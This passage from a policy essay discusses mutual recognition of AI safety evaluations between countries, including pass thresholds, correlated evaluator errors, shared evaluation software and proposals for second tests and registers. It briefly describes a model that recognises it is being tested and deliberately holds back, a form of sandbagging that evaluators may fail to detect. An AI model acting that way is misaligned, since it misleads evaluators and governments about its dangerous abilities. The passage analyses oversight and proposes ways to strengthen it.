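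Some models would remain too close to the threshold to classify. If the true rate were 51%, the countries would need about 9,600 tasks for the usual margin of error to be small enough to distinguish it from 50%. Cybench, the hacking benchmark in the joint tests, has 40. The law would therefore need a default for unresolved cases. Requiring safeguards could burden developers unnecessarily, while not requiring them could leave the public unprotected.

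None of these measures shows that 50% is the right threshold. Britain's AISI reports that members of the International Network have left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a threshold is close to arbitrary. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain and the EU align how they set and measure thresholds, so that they can recognise each other's risk measurements. Two governments could then accept the same score and still choose different thresholds; for example, one with poorly defended hospitals might require safeguards at 30%.

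### When many countries rely on one evaluator

The most serious objection to recognition is that it would spread one evaluator's mistake to every country that accepted the result. Suppose ten institutes each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they tested the model separately and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. If nine accepted the first institute's result instead, the chance would be 20%. The ROCA vulnerability spread through certified products in a similar way.

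In practice, ten separate evaluations would be much less independent than this. The International Network recommends using existing evaluation software, such as Inspect or Moonshot, because evaluators who write their own tend to make mistakes. That is sensible, but a flaw in the shared software could affect every institute that used it. The Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large differences. These comparisons help evaluators find faults in their setup, but they might look for errors only until their results match the developer's.

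Few countries would do a full evaluation of their own, and some already rely informally on Britain's. Britain's institute evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Even without a recognition agreement, a mistake in that evaluation could have spread to other governments, and nobody would have had a list of which ones to notify.

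The best reply to the objection is that an agreement could require a second test. Governments would accept a reassuring result only after another institute reproduced it with separately built software and some tasks of its own. If each institute had an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance that both missed it would be 4%. The other eight institutes could then look for dangers that nobody had tested for. The agreement could also require a register of the governments relying on each result, so that a correction would reach all of them.

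An institute should be able to raise an alarm without waiting for a second institute to confirm its result, but the model should be retested before any lasting restriction. If ten institutes each had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

Repeating a test helps only if the institutes make different mistakes. Suppose that half of each institute's 20% chance of missing the danger came from a weakness they all shared, such as failing to detect when a model recognises a test and holds back. Two institutes would then both miss the danger about 11% of the time, and all ten would still miss it 10% of the time. In that case, governments would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring the model in real use, than from another institute running the same test.
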